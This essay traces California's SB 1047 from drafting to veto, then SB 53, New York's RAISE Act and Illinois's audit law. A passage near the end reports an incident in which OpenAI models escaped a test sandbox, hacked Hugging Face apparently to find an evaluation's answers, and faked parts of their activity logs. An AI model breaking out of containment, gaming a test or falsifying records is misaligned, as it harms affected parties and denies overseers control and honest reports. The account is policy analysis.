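SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. It would have let the state sue developers if they failed to take those precautions and harm followed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

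The bill's supporters wanted something more lasting than President Biden's executive order. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that most companies were already testing their models because of the order. He argued that the bill would make testing a matter of law, "as opposed to an executive order that's rescindable by some future administration". President Trump rescinded the order less than four months after Newsom's veto.

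### From the salons to a bill

Many people in Wiener's district work in AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalled that laboratory employees and start-up founders he trusted had asked him to discuss AI safety. He then attended dinners and "salons" where researchers described their work and worried that the public was depending on companies' non-binding promises. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes mostly from anonymous supporters of the bill, adds that its writer's former girlfriend also explained AI risk to Wiener at his office. She had not known that states had senators, and she prepared for the meeting on the drive there.

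In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an outline known as an intent bill, which California legislators use to invite comments before they write a full text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, lists most of what later appeared in SB 1047. Companies training models above a certain size would disclose which dangers they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs. They would be liable for foreseeable harm, and cloud companies would have to check who was renting enough computing power to train such a model. The state would also build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, joined the British taskforce's advisory board that month.

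Wiener says he texted the outline to venture capitalists and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and that "you could hear a pin drop" in response. He also says he showed a draft of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it, and that some of them thought it reasonable. He did not name them, so nobody can check this. But Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics, describes the early months in much the same way, complaining in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that legislators relied on safety groups because "they were the only ones who showed up". Few people outside the network engaged with the subject until the spring of 2024.

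### Who wrote it

Ball also argues that the Center for AI Safety drafted the bill "in all but name", and that Hendrycks was the main thinker behind it. The legislature's records neither confirm nor rule this out, because they do not show who wrote each clause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists Wiener as the author and three organisations as sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill, campaigns for it and often supplies some of the text.

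Supporters' accounts are fairly close to Ball's. Astral Codex Ten says many of the bill's specifics came from its sponsors. Wiener has said that the first version came from his conversations with many people in the field, and his office said after the veto that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. The Center for AI Safety very probably wrote or shaped much of the technical core.

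"In all but name" still goes too far, because the text also draws on other people's work. The bill took its computation thresholds from Biden's order. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the committee's own substantial amendments, which required outside audits from 2028 and removed an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model was harmless. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but did not sponsor it, had asked before the April hearing for compulsory independent audits, and the Senate committee had suggested that Wiener consider them. This is the clearest sign in the records that a network organisation may have changed the text.

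Of the three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supplied technical knowledge and Hendrycks's contacts. The Center created the Action Fund as a separate organisation because American charities may do only limited lobbying. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told Pirate Wires that its creation followed "lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". If so, Wiener sought out the experts, although people who shared their concerns had already interested him in the subject.

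Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, had about a thousand members worldwide. It made the bill look less like the project of a few researchers, and it later recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Economic Security California Action was a progressive group worried about the power of large companies. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that start-ups needed. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with the idea of CalCompute and suggests that somebody combined its wish list with the safety network's. Wiener's office had traced CalCompute to an earlier Stanford proposal for a national research cloud, so the group probably adapted the idea. The group's involvement gave progressive legislators a reason to vote for the bill even if they doubted that AI could cause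 a catastrophe.

### How the bill would have worked

The final bill applied to "covered models", those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which the Assembly committee's version defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered similar harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and any other harm of comparable gravity.

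*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) summarises the bill's duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of this protocol, which set out how it would test the model and manage its dangers. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents and could not punish employees who took concerns to the authorities.

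The state attorney general would enforce the law and could ask a court for damages or an order to stop a violation. The bill also set civil penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Pillsbury puts these at up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. No official had to approve a model before its release.

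Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. Training takes about 139 million chip-hours and costs about $278 million, so the model exceeds both limits and the company has all the duties described above. If it neglects them and disaster follows, the penalty for a first violation is at most about $28 million. That is a small sum for such a company, so the prospect of paying damages would have mattered more.

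A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on the same chips would have spent about $69 million and had no duties as a developer, however dangerous the model turned out to be. It would also have had none if it had downloaded the larger company's model and retrained it with $9 million of computing power, because a developer who adapted an existing model became responsible for it only at $10 million. Falling prices would have exempted more models. If chips had cost $1 an hour, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $83 million and been exempt.

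### The amendments

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August 2024. Together with changes in May, these amendments made the bill noticeably milder.

| Subject | April 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common tests | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous abilities before training, or adopt strict safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
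| Certification | To a new state office, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, with no new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A Frontier Model Division in the technology department | A nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Audits | Where appropriate | Every year, by an outside auditor |
| Prices | Public, uniform price lists for models and cloud computing | No rule |

The bill's largest changes came in August. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main objection was to the Frontier Model Division, which could issue detailed guidance that the state might enforce before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought the science was too new for that and preferred to let companies design their own precautions and be held responsible for the results.

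On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that met much of this criticism. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments abolished the division, moved its most important tasks to the state's Government Operations Agency and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Courts would consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

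Anthropic was not alone in pressing for these changes. The start-up executive Daniel Jeffries, for example, had told Goldman in July that he objected to the perjury clause and to "a small unelected board". But Anthropic could offer the qualified approval of a company that the law would regulate. In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". It still disliked the checks on cloud customers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

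The final text was so mild that some advocates thought Wiener had conceded too much. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just spent two years at OpenAI, supported the bill but admitted that it did "remarkably little" (Aaronson, *In Support of SB 1047*). He thought people could presumably already sue a company whose carelessness led to catastrophe, and that the bill only made this clearer.

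### Votes and polls

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Wiener recalls that the bill drew almost no reaction for the first three months after its introduction, until a few popular Twitter accounts attacked it. Most senators had therefore made up their minds before they heard much opposition.

The Assembly voted on 28 August. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported 41 votes in favour that evening, while a press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the result as 49 to 15. FastDemocracy's page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 in favour, and Aaronson gives 48 to 16. Members can usually add or change votes after the first count if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences. The Senate then accepted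 the Assembly's amendments, by 29 to 9 according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, another release from his office, or 30 to 9 according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill had lost support in the Senate since May, even though it had become much milder.

Both sides commissioned polls. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents asked a loaded question, which the blog mockingly paraphrases as whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation and create a giant bureaucracy. People from both sides then agreed on neutral wording for a joint poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Wiener has spoken of support "pushing 80%" and mentioned the joint poll as part of his evidence, but that figure must come from another survey. The 62 per cent figure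 is more trustworthy because opponents helped to write the question.

Even a well-worded poll question cannot make people care about its subject. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, compared polls on AI to asking people whether quasars would end the world. Wiener acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than housing or health care. A governor could veto a popular bill on such a subject without much fear of losing votes.

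### The two coalitions

In April the Senate committee listed 41 organisations in favour, including the sponsors, and nine against. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups or small technology firms, and the only union among them was a council of ironworkers. All nine opponents were business associations.

By August the bill had gained both supporters and opponents. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported it from the start, joined Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter to state leaders that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Elon Musk endorsed the bill although it would have covered his own company, xAI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it, though Ball thought the actors mostly disliked AI in general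 and that some did not believe in catastrophic risk.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Several Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for his amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

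### Should developers answer for what others do with a model?

The best argument against the bill concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights so anyone can download and change them. Li warned that developers would not build on a model that somebody might have to shut down. Wiener's amendments largely addressed her concern, since the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controlled.

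Responsibility for altered models was a harder problem. The bill required the original developer to consider what others might do with its model by retraining it cheaply. The Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill, doubted in June that this was possible. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 new examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that training text. Nick Moran, commenting on Aaronson's post, concluded that nobody could test for every such change, so the bill would in effect ban publishing the weights of covered models.

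Aaronson replied that the bill would be nearly useless without this provision, because researchers had shown that retraining easily removes a model's safeguards. He argued that if a company knew its model could help anyone start a pandemic once someone removed the safeguards, it should not publish the weights, and that the purpose of the law was to deter it from doing so.

This argument is convincing for a model known to be capable of great harm. It is weaker where the danger is uncertain, since a cautious company might keep a useful and harmless model closed. The August amendments partly addressed this by making developers liable only for harm that their model had caused or "materially enabled", so a developer would not have been liable if a terrorist had used its model but got no real help from it. A court would still have had to decide what counted as real help.

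Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that the bill would entrench the biggest developers, an objection critics had also made to federal licensing. Supporters replied that the bill exempted nearly every start-up and that Google, Meta and OpenAI were fighting it. The companies' opposition makes it hard to believe that they had arranged the bill for their own benefit, though it might still have helped them.

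OpenAI preferred federal regulation, which Sam Altman had requested from Congress in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and feared that it would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law in place of his own. Anthropic also thought that national security risks might be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

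Another of Aaronson's readers, who signed himself Neil, raised a less familiar objection. He expected companies to copy one another's safety plans, because following common practice would be the best defence in court. If the common plan had a flaw, every company would share it. The bill's supporters could answer that published plans and outside audits would help people find such flaws sooner, but Neil's worry applies to any law that judges companies by what is normal in their industry.

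### Hendrycks's business interests

While the bill was before the legislature, Hendrycks was also a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests and secures AI systems. Ball argued that Gray Swan might sell compliance services if the bill passed. The concern was fair, because a law that required testing and audits would have created customers for such companies. After Pirate Wires reported the connection, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the shares he gave up were worth about $20 million.

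Profit seems an unlikely motive if he gave up that much money to continue the campaign. But giving up the shares before a critic wrote about them would have been more persuasive. He was also an adviser to xAI, one of the few large developers to support the bill.

Ball adds that Open Philanthropy had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety and had also funded California YIMBY, a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. Wiener and the foundation therefore had allies in common, but this is weak evidence that the foundation influenced his views on AI. Wiener had his own reasons for supporting new housing and had met AI researchers in his own city.

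Many opponents had money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz invested in AI companies that the bill might affect and had backed a start-up that Li founded, reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Li did not mention the company in her *Fortune* article against the bill, and neither did the members of Congress who cited her as an independent expert.

### The veto

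In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could therefore give people "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, which meant it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

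Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed these comments while he could still change the text. According to Astral Codex Ten, the bill's exemption for small models was nobody's real reason for opposing it.

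Newsom's point about size was serious because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was falling quickly. But the gap he described resulted partly from concessions to the bill's critics. The April version had also covered models that performed as well as those above the threshold, even if they used less computation. Later versions dropped that clause and added the $100 million minimum cost, which reassured start-ups and researchers. The Government Operations Agency could have changed the computation threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the minimum cost.

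His argument about settings makes sense for software that screens job applicants or advises doctors, because the employer or hospital decides how to use it. It makes less sense for bioweapons, because a terrorist would not follow rules for high-risk users, so the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach.

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that these were Newsom's real reasons. Astral Codex Ten's sources blamed wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. Conway's donation and opposition fit that explanation, but nobody has shown that he changed Newsom's mind. The same blog suggests that Pelosi wanted to deny a success to Wiener, who might compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. That is speculation, and it would explain Pelosi's position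 rather than Newsom's.

A simpler explanation is that Newsom did not want to risk damaging an industry the state's economy depended on. He opened his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported before the veto that he had recently signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia and was promoting AI in state services. Asked about the bill in May, he had said that legislators should respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it. These earlier signs came before the most intense lobbying, so the investors may have been urging a decision he already favoured.

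Newsom supported some AI regulation. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before the veto, and exactly a year after it he signed a less demanding safety bill that Wiener had also written. This suggests that he objected more to SB 1047's liability provisions and cost than to regulating frontier models, though it does not show whether he reached that view alone.

### Winning a legislature but not a governor

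The network's record in Washington had suggested that a few experts do best when a single official can adopt their proposal. In California, they persuaded both chambers of the legislature to pass SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The outcome depended less on how many people had to agree than on who else was trying to persuade them, and when.

Wiener introduced the bill when few companies were paying attention. He was a senior member of the majority party and knew how to advance legislation. The sponsors provided technical answers and brought in famous scientists and allies from outside the AI field. Individual legislators took little risk by supporting a popular bill that affected a handful of companies. Wiener was the policy entrepreneur, in Kingdon's sense, and the network gave him a ready-made proposal.

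None of this gave the network much influence over Newsom, and it had no champion in his office as it did in the legislature. By September the opponents had organised, and they needed to convince only him. He was responsible for the whole state's economy and had known some of the opponents for years. Astral Codex Ten concedes that investors such as Conway had spent decades building political influence, while the safety movement had hardly existed that long. Wiener told Goldman in July that he was in touch with the administration and hoped for comments, but according to his office none came.

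The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was about six short in the Assembly, and California legislators had not overridden a governor since 1979.

Anthropic blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had "underrated" the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". Earlier concessions might have kept some start-ups and academics neutral, but they probably would not have satisfied Andreessen Horowitz or Meta. No one can know whether such concessions would have changed Newsom's decision.

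On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on AI safety rules, and the first member he named was Li. According to Wiener, two of the group's leaders had opposed SB 1047 and one had been more sympathetic. Wiener agreed to wait for the group's report before adding any safety rules to his next bill.

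## The narrower laws that passed: SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, nine months after he vetoed SB 1047. That September he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Wiener had rewritten based on the experts' advice. The Act makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and tell the state about serious accidents, but lets them choose their own precautions. In December Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it along similar lines.

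### The governor's experts

Fei-Fei Li, who had written against SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any bill. It looked back at industries such as tobacco, whose companies had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public. It recommended an approach the group called "trust but verify", in which developers would publish their safety practices and let outsiders assess them, and the state would protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

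*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning for requiring disclosure. AI changes so fast that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose what they know gives officials better evidence for the next law.

All of these recommendations had a counterpart in SB 1047. The experts did not take up the earlier bill's central idea, liability for catastrophic harm. In Haas's terms, they narrowed the alternatives more than they added to them. Newsom's request for the report delayed frontier regulation by a year, but it also made a second veto awkward, because a bill that followed the report would have the backing of people he had chosen.

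### Rewriting the bill

SB 53 began in early 2025 with the two least disputed parts of its predecessor, whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster CalCompute. On 9 July, a few weeks after the report, Wiener added the rules on transparency and incidents. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a release from his office, credits these rules to the working group's recommendations.

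Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), had also sponsored SB 1047. Economic Security California Action still wanted CalCompute. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had since joined Encode AI. The Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The third sponsor was the Secure AI Project, a new policy organisation (Encode AI, 2025). Its co-founder, Thomas Woodside, had written a survey of catastrophic AI risks with Dan Hendrycks in 2023, so the network's organisations had changed more than its people. Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 53, as they had SB 1047. Bruce Reed, who had led the work on President Biden's executive order and was now head of AI at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also endorsed SB 53.

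That summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter by adopting more of the experts' advice, though later changes made it milder. Under the committee's amendments, developers would have to state which levels of ability they treated as dangerous, disclose when a model passed one, and say whether they could shut the model down. The committee also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

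Amendments in early September then weakened the bill. According to the committee's last analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made most incidents reportable only if they had caused actual harm. The revenue limit rose to $500 million. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments left employees with much less protection than the law's supporters advertised.

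OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed it. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 1047 had received 29 or 30 votes at the same stage, so Wiener's concessions had not increased support in the Senate, though they had persuaded the governor.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
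| Scope | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Transparency | A redacted safety protocol | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, including events that only increased the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and mostly after actual harm |
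| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety risks, with an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | None |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with damages if the developer failed | No new liability for harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | Up to $1 million per violation |

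SB 53 works mainly by holding large developers to their own commitments. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks the framework or misleads the public. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. But the law sets no standard for what a framework must achieve, and the Assembly committee said developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

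A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition could explain this just as well as the law could. The penalties are also too small to affect a company's decision much. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

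Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models can't have been decisive in his 2024 veto, since he signed SB 53 a year later with the same gap. SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts more companies than SB 1047 would have. It answers his objection only with a legislative finding that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

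### New York's rewrite

New York's bill came from Alex Bores, a former software engineer who represents part of Manhattan in the State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn. Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it, as they did SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025, a month before Wiener added his transparency rules to SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It used SB 1047's limits of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would have had to report incidents that showed an increased risk of such harm. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

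In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it straight afterwards, a procedure known as a chapter amendment. Hochul used it to ask for a different law, whereas Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood. City & State New York (2025) describes Hochul's first proposal as "a complete rewrite", which the sponsors resisted until legislative leaders won back some of their provisions.

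She signed the original bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The replacement text became law on 27 March 2026.

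Much of that text comes from California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the New York law covers the same models as SB 53 and that its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The final version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that an audit requirement was "quietly stripped" during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Hochul's complaint about vagueness may also have been sincere, but it doesn't explain why the penalties were cut by 90 percent.

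The sponsors did keep two provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules. It could therefore make a general duty precise without new legislation, whereas California's emergency office mainly receives reports. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so how the office will use that power is unknown.

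### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks before the law required them, so it is hard to tell how much new information it has produced. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers file incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Both are confidential. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027, so the public does not yet know whether any company has reported an incident.

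The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards for the evaluation, and the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied software to their test environment. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in about four days.

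At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, this was because the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, and because the Act makes an exception for safety evaluations.

The second reason is open to argument. The Act covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A bolder agency might have told OpenAI to report, but the office's spokesperson said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving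 an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the vetoed bill's reportable incidents included those in which a model acted on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. The risk assessments it required before a model was used did not apply to a company's own evaluations, and a yearly audit could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI had not found itself. Calvin's more modest claim, that the state could by then have been working out how to run compulsory audits, is easier to accept. An auditor with a legal mandate would have been harder to restrict than METR and Redwood Research were.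 OpenAI allowed them to investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity and got them to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

The state eventually acted on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office learned this through its own investigation, and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the company's reply that it had published a detailed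 technical account, had commissioned an independent one, and was being singled out for a problem every major laboratory had found. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

If the allegation is true, SB 53 defined an incident too narrowly for its purpose. The law was meant to give officials early evidence about loss of control, but it did not require a report of the clearest example in its first year.

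OpenAI had by then changed its position. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that the expense could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he conceded that the precautions might still be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued against state rules on the grounds that they would burden small companies. It made the new request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time to act on it.

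### The return of audits

Illinois went further than California or New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the California model but adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require one. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. According to NYU Stern's account, the technology lobby fought the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

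The audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits under SB 1047 would have begun in 2026. That gap matches an estimate by a former OpenAI employee, who told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have advanced state policy by about two years.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has followed Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognised system for independent AI audits, through two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. If auditing firms come to depend on this work, they may help the rules last, as Patashnik would expect. Ziosi and colleagues still thought in November that California needed better assessors and fuller reports of serious incidents.

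Support for the basic approach has also spread beyond the network. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois legislators estimated that the three states with such laws make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state.

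### Who held the pen?

This sequence can be read as a success for persistent policy entrepreneurs. Wiener lost in 2024, kept most of his allies and returned with a bill the governor could accept. He told KQED that he had "worked very hard with the governor" to get there. This fits Kingdon's theory that a proposal that fails in one window can return in the next in an altered form. The network had also prepared the material before Newsom's experts met. Wiener's 2023 outline included published safety plans, and SB 1047 included incident reports and whistleblower protections.

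On another reading, the experts and the companies took over the drafting. Newsom chose the experts, one of whom had opposed the earlier bill, and their report determined which parts of that bill came back. The parts that survived largely required what the big developers were already doing. Encode itself promoted SB 53 as a bill that "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In New York, the governor replaced much of a bill that both chambers had passed.

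The experts had more influence over which subjects the laws covered than over how strict the laws were. Both laws left out outside audits, although Newsom's experts had recommended independent assessment and Bores and Gounardes did not choose to drop it from the RAISE Act. In both states, the last cuts came in bargaining with a governor who was listening to the industry. The network supplied most of the ideas but could not protect the costly ones until Illinois, where two of the largest developers had stopped resisting.

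The companies' influence was also less uniform than the second reading implies. Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI later asked for stricter rules than the ones it had opposed. OpenAI changed its position after an embarrassing attack by its own models, an event that campaigners had no part in.

By late 2026 the camps were becoming difficult to tell apart. Cuéllar wrote *Trust but Verify* with a group that included two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Michael Chen, and Stephen Clare, who had worked on Bengio's safety report. Dean Ball, the persistent critic of SB 1047, advised on it. By the time it came out in November, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic and Ball to OpenAI. Clare was at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Chen had joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

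## How opponents, companies and campaigners widened the contest

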